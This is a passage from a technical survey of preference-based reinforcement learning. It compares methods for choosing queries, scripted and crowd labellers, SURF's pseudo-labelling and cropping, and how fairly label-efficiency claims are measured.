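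These teachers are still a simplified model of people. Their judgements depend on the true reward rather than on what the clips look like. The skipping teacher rejects pairs of bad clips, whereas the person in the few-shot trials skipped pairs that were too hard to judge. A 10% error rate may also be too low. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites research on language models and gives about 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement between human labellers. If two labellers make independent mistakes equally often, 25% disagreement means each is wrong about 15% of the time.

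### Choosing clips that look different

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, select pairs in which the robot moves a lot and in different directions. For each clip, the program estimates how tightly the gripper's positions cluster around a point $p$:

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{p - p_i}{h}\right)$$

where $p_i$ are the gripper's $n$ positions in the clip, $K$ is a bell curve and $h$ is its width. The motion score of a pair is 1 divided by the sum of these densities over all the positions in both clips. Suppose the gripper moves along a line and $h$ is 1 cm. If it stays still for 50 steps, the density is 0.40 at every step. If it moves 1 cm per step, the density is only about 0.02. Two still clips score 0.025, a still clip and a moving one score 0.048, and two moving clips score 0.5. The program keeps the 30% of candidate pairs with the highest scores.

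The method then finds the main axis of movement in each clip by principal component analysis, takes the dot product of the two axes, and shows the teacher the pairs with the lowest values. But an axis has no forward or backward direction, so its sign is arbitrary. Two clips of the same leftward movement can therefore score +1 or −1, and −1 would make them look like the most different pair possible. Unless the code fixes the sign, the method could show the teacher some near-duplicates.

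SENIOR also changes how the agent explores. It divides the density of gripper positions in the labelled clips by their density in the agent's recent experience, and gives a bonus where the ratio is high. If a position near a lock has densities of 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is 3, whereas a familiar starting position with densities of 0.3 and 0.6 gets 0.5. SENIOR rescales these ratios to between 0 and 1 and adds them to the learned reward, with a weight that starts at 0.1 and shrinks over time. On the Door Lock task, the agent was concentrating on the area around the lock by 200,000 steps, while an agent using RUNE's bonus for uncertain rewards showed no clear focus there.

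Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks with 250 or 1,000 labels and five runs each. After a million steps, it raised PEBBLE's average success rate from 53% to 86% and MRN's from 54% to 97%, while QPA reached 53%. On Door Lock, MRN with SENIOR succeeded almost every time with 250 labels, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. Selection and exploration each improved on plain MRN, and using both worked best. On a physical arm, the best policy from each method made 20 attempts per task. SENIOR's policy opened a door in 85% of attempts and a box in 90%, while no other method exceeded 55% on either task.

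A scripted teacher supplied the labels, so these gains can't come from making queries easier to answer, but they may come from showing the teacher more relevant behaviour. In a separate test, making 10% of the labels wrong sharply reduced performance with SENIOR's selection, so its benefit with people depends on whether they answer such pairs more accurately. The motion score would also work poorly for a task such as holding an object still, because it rejects the clips that show success.

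Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, get different-looking clips by training three policies at once. One of them, the anchor, only maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for behaving in recognisable ways. A classifier looks at a state and estimates the probability $q(i|s)$ that policy $i$ produced it, and policy $i$ is trained on

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \ln q(i|s)$$

with $\lambda = 0.25$ on the locomotion tasks. If the classifier can't tell the three policies apart, $q$ is 1/3 and the second term is −0.27. If it recognises the policy with 90% confidence, the term is −0.03. (The program also normalises and clips the bonus.) A policy only gets the bonus while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, which discourages behaviour that is distinctive but useless. After each feedback session, the other two policies copy the anchor's networks, and the program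 suspends the bonus for about 5,000 steps while they adapt to the new reward.

The experiments simulate a teacher who can't judge close pairs. If two clips' true totals differ by less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the larger total, the teacher answers at random. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, the teacher guesses between clips with totals of 30 and 28. PB² and QPA performed about equally well with a perfect teacher. On Walker walking at $\epsilon = 0.1$, with 100 labels and ten runs, PB² scored about 750, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. This supports the case for distinguishable clips better than SENIOR's results do, because PB²'s advantage appears when the teacher has trouble with similar clips.

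The simulated teacher guesses on close pairs, though, which is harsher than necessary. Driss and colleagues say it follows B-Pref's tie-giving teacher, but that teacher answers "equal" instead of guessing, and its ties did no harm. Close pairs might therefore do less harm when a person can answer "equal", and PB²'s advantage might shrink.

PB² also had mixed results with very few labels. In a simple navigation task, its return was −211 with four labels, compared with −406 for QPA, but QPA did slightly better with ten labels. In a maze, PB² was the worst of the five methods with eight labels and the best with 20.

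In another test, each policy had its own reward network from an ordinary ensemble, without the diversity bonus. The policies ended up behaving alike, and the method did about as well as QPA. So training several reward networks from different starting weights was not enough to produce varied clips.

When all the behaviour comes from recordings, the program can't create new clips, but it can learn which pairs people find hard to compare. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) learns this from skipped queries. Its encoder turns each clip into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for two clips closer together if the teacher skipped the comparison and further apart if the teacher gave a preference.

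That loss ignores *which* clip won, so CLARIFY adds another that compares two answered queries at a time. If $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the codes of the preferred and rejected clips in one query, $z'_+$ and $z'_-$ are those in another, and $\ell$ is distance, training increases

$$\ell(z_+, z'_-) + \ell(z'_+, z_-) - \ell(z_+, z'_+) - \ell(z_-, z'_-)$$

This moves winning clips closer to each other, and does the same for losing clips. A hundred answered queries can be paired in 4,950 ways, which helps when labels are scarce. The assumption is crude, because a mediocre clip counts as a winner whenever the other clip was worse, but these cases should partly cancel out over many queries.

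To choose new queries, the program checks how often the teacher has answered pairs at each distance. Suppose the teacher gave a preference for 30% of close pairs, 60% of medium pairs and 80% of distant pairs. If the three kinds are equally common, the teacher would be able to answer about 57% of randomly chosen pairs. CLARIFY's sampling formula would choose 4% close, 25% medium and 71% distant pairs, which raises the share to 73%. From the pairs sampled this way, the program picks those with the most disagreement.

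Mu and colleagues tested this with a scripted teacher that skipped similar clips, at two levels of strictness. CLARIFY had the highest average score in 17 of 18 comparisons, over six runs each. On the seven Meta-World tasks, its success rate averaged 58% at the milder level and 55% at the stricter one. OPRL, an earlier method that chooses queries by disagreement alone, averaged 46% and 40%. Mu and colleagues also report that, in a small test with people who gave 20 labels per run, the clips in CLARIFY's queries were easier to tell apart and its policies did better. The encoder needs some skipped and answered queries before it can help, so it can't improve the first session.

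### Telling the person what to look at

A pair of clips may be hard to judge because they differ in several ways at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tell the person which difference to consider.

The robot starts with demonstrations, for instance of carrying a mug of coffee. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from a person or a laptop. An earlier method detects which features the demonstrator handled inconsistently, and a language model identifies irrelevant ones. The robot keeps its weight estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the inconsistent ones, and sets the irrelevant weights close to zero. Choosing queries by mutual information then favours pairs that differ in the inconsistent features. The robot also tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to focus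 on it.

Suppose path $A$ gains 1.0 in reward over path $B$ by staying further from the person, but loses 1.5 by being too high above the table. Someone who weighs up everything prefers $A$ with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5}) = 0.38$. Someone who considers only the distance from the person prefers $A$ with probability 0.73, and their answer is much clearer evidence that distance is good.

In simulation, correcting the starting estimates improved the normalised reward by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 set-ups. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries.

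Merker and colleagues then tested both ideas on 12 people. Each person tried all four combinations of old or corrected estimates, with or without an explanation, and each combination involved two tasks with ten queries each. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made queries easier to answer and reduced the workload participants reported, while the corrected estimates had no effect on workload.

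Focusing on one feature has a drawback. The answers show that distance from the person matters, but not how much compared with height above the table. In simulations with one badly taught feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few queries and then fell. One participant was unsure how far to prioritise the named feature, and the participants' rankings showed no significant preference for having explanations. The study also specified which feature was badly taught, which a real system would have to work out. The approach needs a short list of known features, so PEBBLE's reward networks, which learn their own, couldn't use it directly.

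### How well scripted teachers represent people

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether a scripted teacher can stand in for people. They trained the Walker to stand, walk and run, using labels from either a perfect scripted teacher or a crowd. Each policy received 1,000 labels in ten sessions, the last at step 190,000. In the crowd condition, fifty people judged every pair, and the majority decided the label. The majority answer was "cannot tell" for at most 27 of the 200 pairs in a session.

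The table gives returns as a fraction of what SAC earned with the true reward at the same stage, averaged over ten seeds:

| Stage | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 steps of training after the first batch of labels | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
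| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the first comparison, the crowd and the scripted teacher labelled the same clips, and the crowd's labels worked better. After that, the two sets of labels worked almost equally well until the last session, when the scripted teacher's were better. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people give less useful guidance once the clips resemble the target behaviour. Keeping only the pairs on which the crowd strongly agreed did not meaningfully improve the policies.

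The late gap is hard to interpret because the score comes from the same formula that the scripted teacher uses. If people liked a way of standing that the formula rates poorly, the crowd-trained policy would lose points for doing what they wanted. The crowd and the scripted teacher agreed least on standing, which also has the largest gap. But crowd training doesn't always produce the behaviour people ask for either, since the policy that the crowd taught to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground.

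In another respect, the study probably makes human teachers look more reliable than they are. A majority vote of 50 people removes most individual mistakes, but it required 50,000 judgements for the 1,000 labels used. One person working alone would give noisier labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested that labelling errors, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labelling speed may explain why human labels often did worse than scripted ones in their Atari experiments. On Q\*bert, the short clips may have been confusing.

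People may also judge clips by something other than total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the usual model with one based on *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available from that state. For example, a clip of a running Walker that stumbles but keeps going may have higher total reward, but also more regret, than a clip of a fallen Walker getting up skilfully. When simulated teachers followed each model exactly, learning from regret-based preferences led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size. Judging by regret may be one reason the crowd did better on early clips, where the Walker was mostly struggling, although Metcalf and colleagues didn't test this.

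A human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's preferences also depend on what they believe the agent can do, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. Someone who thinks a robot can't recover from a stumble might prefer a slow, safe gait to a faster one. Scripted teachers are therefore useful for comparing versions of an algorithm early in training, but a poor guide to how many human labels the final improvements will take.

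### Checks during labelling

Without a hidden reward, a person's accuracy can't be measured directly, but repeating queries gives an estimate. If the person is wrong with probability $e$ each time, independently, two answers to the same query differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. This is 18% at 90% accuracy and 37.5% at 75%, where the few-shot method began to suffer. In 20 repeats, about 4 answers would change at 90% accuracy and about 7 or 8 at 75%. Either accuracy could produce either count by chance, so 20 repeats can reveal a serious problem but can't measure accuracy precisely. Swapping the left and right clips when repeating a query also shows whether the person habitually picks one side. Repeats can't detect a consistent misunderstanding, such as rewarding speed when the task is to walk, so the person should also watch the current policy from time to time.

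It helps to record the skip rate separately for random and selected queries. If people answer 90% of random queries but only 50% of selected ones, an answer to a selected query has to be at least 1.8 times as useful as an answer to a random one to justify the selection. If that seems unlikely, the program can ask more random queries or filter out pairs that look too similar.

"Equal" and "can't tell" should be separate buttons, because only a tie provides a label. Ties can still improve the reward, so a high tie rate isn't necessarily a fault. If ties become common late in training, though, the clips may have become too similar for further comparisons to help. Longer clips or more varied behaviour may then be worth trying before collecting the remaining labels.

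The program can also flag answers that contradict a confident prediction. RIME's filter discards or reverses such labels automatically, but if the person is still available, the program can show them the pair and ask again.

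## Getting more training pairs from each label: SURF

RIME's filter overrides a teacher's label when it contradicts a very confident prediction. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) uses confident predictions as labels for pairs that no teacher has seen, and the replay buffer holds billions of such pairs.

SURF changes only how the reward networks learn. In the experiments, the rest of the system is PEBBLE. Each update of the reward network has five steps:

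1. The program draws a batch of labelled pairs and four times as many unlabelled ones.
2. The network predicts which clip is better in each unlabelled pair, and the program takes the likelier answer as a pseudo-label.
3. The program drops every pseudo-label whose predicted probability doesn't exceed a threshold $\tau$.
4. It shortens the clips in all the remaining pairs at random, which Park and colleagues call temporal cropping.
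5. The network trains on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together.

### Pseudo-labels from confident predictions

If $(A, B, y)$ is a labelled pair and $(A', B')$ an unlabelled one with pseudo-label $\hat y$, the combined loss is

$$L_{\text{SURF}} = L(A, B, y) + \lambda\, L(A', B', \hat y)\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\hat P > \tau\right]$$

where $L$ is the usual preference loss, averaged over the batch, and $\hat P$ is the predicted probability of the likelier answer. The last factor is 1 if the prediction passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 1. They used a threshold of 0.999 on Window Open, Sweep Into and the Cheetah, and 0.99 on the other tasks.

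These thresholds sound stricter than they are. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of $\tau$ corresponds to a difference of $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$ between the two total rewards:

| Threshold | Difference in total reward | Difference per step over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.9 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.092 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.138 |

Each predicted reward lies between −1 and 1, so the rewards for two steps can differ by up to 2. An average difference of less than 5% of this maximum is enough to pass the 0.99 threshold.

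Because a pseudo-label always agrees with the current prediction, it can only make the network more confident, and its effect is weak. At a predicted probability of 0.99, the slope of the loss is −0.01, compared with −0.5 for a real label on a pair predicted at 0.5. Cropping strengthens the effect because the pseudo-label comes from the full clips but the loss applies to the shortened ones. If the full clips differ by 4.8 in total reward, the prediction is 0.992 and the pair passes the confidence threshold. If the shortened clips differ by only 2.0, their prediction is 0.88 and the slope is −0.12. The network then learns to rank the shortened pair the same way as the full one.

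At each feedback session, the program draws new unlabelled pairs uniformly at random. It draws 100 for each pair the teacher is asked about if the total budget is under 1,000 labels, and 10 otherwise. A Walker session with 10 labels and a Quadruped session with 100 therefore both add 1,000 unlabelled pairs. The teacher's queries and the pseudo-labels tend to cover different pairs, because the teacher judges pairs on which the networks disagree, while the threshold limits pseudo-labels to pairs with confident predictions.

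### Temporal cropping

SURF records clips of 60 steps. For each pair, it picks a random length between 45 and 55 steps and keeps a run of that length from each clip. The runs can start at different steps but must be equally long, because the preference predictor compares sums of predicted rewards. If the length is 50, SURF might keep steps 4–53 of clip $A$ and steps 9–58 of clip $B$, and train on the shortened pair with the teacher's original label. Each pair has about 1,400 possible crops, and SURF draws a new one each time the pair comes up in training.

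The crops add no new answers from the teacher, only the assumption that the preference holds throughout the clip. Suppose the network fits a label by giving high rewards to the first five steps of $A$ and equal rewards to everything else in both clips. For any crop that leaves out those five steps, it predicts 0.5, and the slope of −0.5 pushes it to raise the rewards in the rest of $A$ relative to those in the other clip. Cropping therefore spreads the credit for a preference over the whole clip.

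Cropping preserves the label when movement is steady. If the Cheetah runs at 4 m/s in one clip and 3 m/s in the other, the faster clip earns 0.1 more reward per step in every crop. On Control Suite tasks, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, so removing up to 15 steps from each clip can change the difference between their totals by at most 15. A clip whose total is higher by more than 15, or an average of 0.25 per step, still has the higher total in every crop.

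Cropping can make a label wrong when the decisive part of a clip is short. Suppose that in clip $A$ a robot arm fumbles for 55 steps, earning 0.10 per step, and then opens a window, earning 1.0 in each of the last five. In clip $B$ it hovers by the handle for all 60 steps and earns 0.15 per step. The totals are 10.5 and 9.0, so the scripted teacher prefers $A$. If both clips are cropped to 50 steps and $A$ keeps its first 50, the totals are 5.0 and 7.5, but $A$ is still labelled as the preferred clip. About half of random crops leave out all five successful steps, and each one trains the network to rank fumbling above hovering by the handle.

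A person who judges a clip by how it ends would give many labels of this kind. Cutting steps only from the start of each clip would keep the ending but make the crops less varied.

### Results

Park and colleagues compared SURF with PEBBLE on six Meta-World manipulation tasks and three Control Suite tasks, using a scripted teacher, equal numbers of labels and five runs each. SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all six manipulation tasks and matched SAC trained with the true reward on four of them. On Window Open with 400 labels, SURF succeeded about 100% of the time and PEBBLE about 50%. The next section covers their claim that SURF needs about a sixth as many labels on this task. On Walker, SURF beat PEBBLE with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, and its advantage was largest with 50 and 100.

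SURF's two parts, pseudo-labels and cropping, each improved PEBBLE on Walker with 100 labels, and using both worked best. The pattern was similar on Window Open with 400 labels and on Hammer with 10,000.

Park and colleagues also tried two other ways of altering the clips. Multiplying all the states in a clip by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, but less than cropping did. Adding random noise to the states made PEBBLE worse. Neither gave further improvement when combined with cropping. The amount of cropping mattered little. Cropping helped when lengths varied by 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps either side of the middle length, though 20 was slightly worse than 10.

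SURF also worked with a range of pseudo-label settings on the Walker with 100 labels. Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 all worked, but 0.95, a usual choice for image classifiers, did worse. Park and colleagues suggest that the best threshold may be higher here because there are only two possible answers. Using seven unlabelled pairs per labelled pair did slightly worse than using four, possibly because the network overfitted to its own labels. The weight $\lambda$ made the most difference of the three settings, and Park and colleagues expect that tuning it would improve their results.

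SURF also worked when the agent saw only 84×84-pixel images. With 200 labels on the Walker, it performed about as well as the same image-based algorithm trained on the true reward. But this experiment relied much less on pseudo-labels, giving them a weight of 0.1 instead of 1 and using one unlabelled pair per labelled pair instead of four. Cropping may therefore account for most of this result. The tests of SURF's separate parts don't show whether it does, because they all used joint positions and velocities instead of images.

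Hu and colleagues later ran SURF's published code as a baseline for QPA, again with five runs. The table gives returns for the locomotion tasks and success rates for the Meta-World tasks:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walking | 60 | 205 | 544 |
| Walker walking | 100 | 389 | 611 |
| Walker walking | 150 | 571 | 830 |
| Cheetah running | 60 | 301 | 379 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 |
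| Cheetah running | 140 | 499 | 591 |
| Quadruped walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 |
| Door Unlock | 2,000 | 74% | 51% |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 47% |
| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 50% |

SURF beat PEBBLE in 9 of 15 settings, including five on other locomotion tasks. Its gain on Walker is large and appears at every budget, but the manipulation results favour PEBBLE. Success rates on those three manipulation tasks vary by about 40 percentage points between runs, so any one of the differences could be chance. Hu and colleagues were also testing a competing method and didn't tune SURF's threshold for these tasks. Even so, the table is a reason not to assume that the Window Open result is typical.

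The Quadruped result agrees with an earlier criticism by Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023). In *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, they point out that SURF's published curves show no gain on the Quadruped, although Park and colleagues describe SURF as significantly better than PEBBLE on the locomotion tasks.

### When confident errors reinforce themselves

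Suppose the reward network has so far learned only to reward the Walker's torso height, and the program draws an unlabelled pair of clips. The Walker stands still in one clip and strides forward with its torso a little lower in the other. If the network gives standing still 0.1 more reward per step, the totals over 60 steps differ by 6, and the predicted probability that standing still is better is 0.998. This passes the threshold, so the program labels standing still as better, although the teacher would have preferred the stride. Each update on that pair then raises the predicted probability slightly.

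Researchers working on image classifiers call this *confirmation bias*. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) recommends several protections against it, including a minimum number of real labels in every batch and soft pseudo-labels, which keep the predicted probability instead of rounding it to 0 or 1. SURF has the first protection, because a fifth of the pairs it draws for each batch have real labels, but it rounds its pseudo-labels.

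A real label can also correct a mistake quickly. If the teacher labelled the pair in the example, the slope would be nearly 1 in the right direction, compared with about 0.002 from the pseudo-label. The program makes new pseudo-labels at every update, so the wrong one would soon disappear. But the teacher may never see such a pair, because selection by disagreement passes over it if all three reward networks make the same mistake.

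Confidence can also rise without accuracy improving, because training tends to scale up rewards that already fit the labels. Doubling every reward turns a prediction of 0.91 into 0.99, so a pair that failed the threshold now passes it, although the network has learned nothing new about it. *Label smoothing*, which softens the training labels, counters this. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (2024) reports that smoothing reduces overfitting in the reward model and helps when labels are few. But smoothing is hard to combine with SURF, because a network that exactly fits labels of 0.95 and 0.05 predicts 0.95 on those pairs, which is below both of SURF's thresholds.

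The clearest evidence of harm comes from experiments with teachers who make mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with four earlier methods, using a scripted teacher that gave wrong answers at five different rates, up to 30%. Averaged over ten runs at each rate, PEBBLE scored 692 on the Walker and SURF only 211. On the Cheetah the scores were 605 and 341. SURF was the worst of the five methods on all three locomotion tasks and did worse than PEBBLE on all three manipulation tasks. They conclude that methods designed to use fewer labels depend too much on the quality of those labels. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of pseudo-labels from that of cropping, which also copies each wrong label into many training pairs.

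One remedy is a stricter filter. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps a pseudo-label only if the average prediction of three reward networks is confident and their individual predictions are close together. The second condition matters only if the first is fairly loose. If three predictions average 0.99, their standard deviation can't exceed 0.014, but if they average 0.80, it can be as high as 0.28.

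They also prove a bound that shows what wrong pseudo-labels cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss on new pairs is at most

$$\hat L + \eta\,\Omega + 4\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(N_l + N_u)}}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ is the largest share of pseudo-labels that may be wrong, and $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how flexible the reward network is, and $N_l$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs. With 100 real labels and $\delta = 0.05$, adding 10,000 pseudo-labels reduces the last term from 0.41 to 0.04. If $\Omega$ is 4.6, which is the loss when a prediction of 0.99 is wrong, the term $\eta\Omega$ cancels that gain once about 8% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. The bound is too loose to make 8% a practical limit, but it shows that more pseudo-labels can't compensate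 for a high error rate. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* cites a similar figure from experiments, in which Bradley–Terry reward models got worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong.

LEASE learns from recordings and generates its unlabelled clips with a learned model of the robot's physics. Liu and colleagues used the first 100 of a dataset's 2,000 labels and report performance comparable to the baseline's. They warn that a very strict filter leaves a narrow range of clips, which can make the reward less accurate.

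*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which trains language-model reward models for individual users, filters pseudo-labels with a different measure of confidence. It uses only real labels to estimate how often the user chose answers with a given score, and it pseudo-labels an answer only if that share is very high or very low. Doubling every score doesn't change these shares, so larger rewards alone can't push an answer past the threshold. PerSPL also restarts the reward model from random weights before each new round so that old mistakes don't carry over in the weights.

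PerSPL labels single answers instead of pairs, which creates a problem that SURF avoids. Preference labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so answers to one prompt might score 101 and 100 while answers to another score 1 and 0, and no single threshold would separate good answers from bad ones. PerSPL adds a loss that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, with 25 labelled pairs per user, it predicted 83.0% of preferences correctly, compared with 81.3% for the best earlier method. For new users with 12 labelled pairs, the figures were 81.0% and 78.4%. These gains are modest and apply only to the reward model's accuracy.

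*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists image-classification methods that replace the fixed threshold with a separate one for each class or one that adapts automatically. Separate thresholds would do little for preferences, because swapping the two clips swaps the classes. A threshold that rose with the network's overall confidence might help with growing rewards.

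### Other ways to multiply labels

QPA keeps SURF's cropping but drops its pseudo-labels. Hu and colleagues cut 20 pairs of 35 to 45 steps from each labelled 50-step pair in a batch, while SURF cuts only one. With 100 labels this gives 2,000 training pairs, but they are far from independent, because any two crops of the same clip share at least 20 steps. Hu and colleagues also tried 0, 10 and 100 crops per label. More crops didn't always help, and 20 was generally a good choice. QPA beat SURF in all 15 settings mentioned above, so an agent can evidently do well without pseudo-labels. This doesn't show that pseudo-labels are harmful, because QPA also uses different queries and a different replay scheme.

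Verma and colleagues object that a pseudo-label reduces the network's predicted rewards to a choice of clip, which discards most of the prediction. They instead train directly on unlabelled clips, using two extra losses. The first assumes that the teacher would like any unlabelled clip, so it pulls that clip's predicted rewards towards those of preferred clips and away from those of rejected ones. This assumption is strange, because the buffer also contains many clips of the agent falling. The second loss makes the distance between two states in the reward network's internal representation match the number of steps the agent took to get from one to the other, which requires no guess about preferences.

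Each loss improved on PEBBLE, and the two together worked better still. With 1,000 labels on Quadruped, the agent did about as well as SAC trained on the true reward (about 980), while PEBBLE scored about 400. With 10,000 labels on Sweep Into, the agent succeeded almost every time, compared with about 75% for SURF. Verma and colleagues tested only these two tasks, and they took SURF's figure from its published curves instead of running SURF themselves.

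A program can also generate new clips. *SEQUEL* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2024) trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each clip into a short code and can turn codes back into clips. The method interpolates between the codes of labelled clips to produce new pairs that resemble those people have already judged, and it avoids pairs whose predicted preference is too uncertain. Marta and colleagues report that the learned reward generalised better without extra human labels, and they also tested the method with people in a simulated social navigation task. Unlike a crop, an interpolated clip may show a movement that the robot can't physically make, so the quality of the autoencoder matters.

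The teacher can also supply several comparisons in one answer. A ranking of five clips implies ten pairwise preferences, if the teacher's preferences are consistent. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* has a vision-language model rank groups of clips and trains the reward network with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. For the order $A$, $B$, $C$, the predicted probability is

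$$\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}+e^{R(C)}} \times \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(B)}+e^{R(C)}}$$

which is the probability of picking $A$ first and then $B$ from the remaining two. A person would need longer to rank five clips than to compare two, so the saving in human time is smaller than the number of pairs suggests.

Unlike SURF's pseudo-labels, labels from an outside model can contradict the reward network, so a confident mistake by that model can do more damage in a single update. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that mean absolute error suits these noisy labels better than cross-entropy. If the network predicts 0.99 and the label is 0, the slope of cross-entropy is 0.99, whereas that of the absolute error is only $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. When Cheng and colleagues trained PEBBLE with a teacher that was wrong 30% of the time, switching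 to the absolute error raised its success rate on Button-press from 22% to 71%, but its return on Walker only from 431 to 453.

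## Comparing label efficiency fairly

According to their papers, SURF needs about a sixth as many labels as PEBBLE, and few-shot preference learning needs a twentieth. Each comparison is a ratio of label counts from two experiments, so it depends on how well those experiments match. The table lists the main set-ups and includes SENIOR as a recent method. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the Control Suite and the second is for Meta-World.

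| Method | Tasks | Labels per run | Steps per clip | Runs | Teacher | Data needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 3; 6 | 400–1,400; 2,500–50,000 | 50; 10 | 10 | Scripted; its authors for new behaviours | None |
| SURF | 3; 6 | 50–1,000; 400–10,000 | 60, cropped to 45–55 | 5 | Scripted | None |
| Few-shot | 6 Meta-World | 200–2,500 | 25 | 5 | Scripted; four people in smaller trials | 1.5 million labels from ten earlier tasks |
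| SDP | 4; 5 | 48–500; 200–7,500 | 50 | 5 | Scripted; 16 volunteers | 50,000 random steps and the lowest possible reward |
| QPA | 6; 3 | 60–10,000; 2,000–3,000 | 50, cropped to 35–45 | 5 | Scripted; its authors on one task | None |
| SENIOR | 6 Meta-World | 250 or 1,000 | — | 5 | Scripted | None |

### SURF's factor of six

Park and colleagues report that SURF matches SAC on Window Open with 400 labels, while PEBBLE needs 2,500. They took the second number from the PEBBLE paper, where Meta-World clips had only 10 steps. SURF's clips have 60. Each label covers two clips, so the teacher judges

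$$2{,}500 \times 2 \times 10 = 50{,}000 \text{ steps for PEBBLE}, \qquad 400 \times 2 \times 60 = 48{,}000 \text{ steps for SURF}$$

or about 40,000 for SURF if only the 50 steps left after an average crop count. By this measure SURF saves almost nothing.

Steps are also the wrong unit, because they leave out the time a person needs to decide. Suppose the two clips play side by side at 25 steps per second and each choice takes two more seconds. PEBBLE's labels then take 100 minutes and SURF's take 29, a ratio of 3.4 instead of 6.25.

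PEBBLE might also have managed with fewer than 2,500 labels, which is just the smallest budget that Lee and colleagues used on any Meta-World task. The timing of the queries differed too. PEBBLE's teacher answered 64 queries every 2,400 steps, which uses up 2,500 labels in about 94,000 steps of training. SURF's teacher answered 10 every 5,000 steps, so 400 labels lasted for 200,000 steps and covered more of the agent's later behaviour.

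The comparison within the SURF paper avoids most of these problems. With 400 labels each, SURF succeeded about 100% of the time and PEBBLE about 50%. That is good evidence of an improvement on this task, but it doesn't show how many times more labels PEBBLE needs. To measure that, someone would have to run PEBBLE with long clips and increasing label budgets until it matched SURF's success rate.

### The labels behind the factor of twenty

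The clip-length problem doesn't affect few-shot learning's factor of 20, since Hejna and Sadigh used 25-step clips for both methods. But they tested PEBBLE at only two label budgets, the few-shot method's own and one 20 times as large. PEBBLE failed at the smaller budget and did about as well as the few-shot method at the larger one, so it could have matched the few-shot method at any budget in between.

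The factor also leaves out the 1.5 million pre-training labels from the ten earlier tasks. Taking the factor of 20 at face value, the table shows how many new tasks of each kind it would take to save that many labels:

| New task | Few-shot labels | PEBBLE labels | Saved per task | New tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close or Door Close | 200 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 395 |
| Door Unlock or Button Press | 500 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 158 |
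| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 | 19,000 | 79 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 | 47,500 | 32 |

With an even mix of the six tasks, pre-training saves an average of about 15,500 labels per new task. It would take 97 new tasks to save as many labels as pre-training used, and Meta-World has only 50 tasks in total.

Whether the earlier labels matter to the comparison depends on where they come from. If reward functions already exist for the old tasks, a program can generate 1.5 million labels with almost no effort, and the factor of 20 fairly describes the reduction in labels for the next task. If people had to supply the earlier labels at three to five seconds each, they would need 1,250 to 2,080 hours, or seven months to a year of full-time work.

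The method may not need so many labels for pre-training. If 15,500 were enough, the labels saved on the first average task would make up for them. Wang and colleagues got poor results with 300, which leaves a very wide range to explore.

SDP needs no labels beforehand, although someone has to know the lowest possible reward and be confident that random behaviour deserves it.

Labels can also differ in how much information they contain. Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP with ratings as well as preferences, and with ratings SDP came close to SAC using as few as 60. The scripted teacher rated each clip by giving the exact sum of its true rewards. No person could supply that number, and it contains far more information than the single bit in a preference, so 60 ratings and 60 preferences are not the same budget.

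### Labels in human hours

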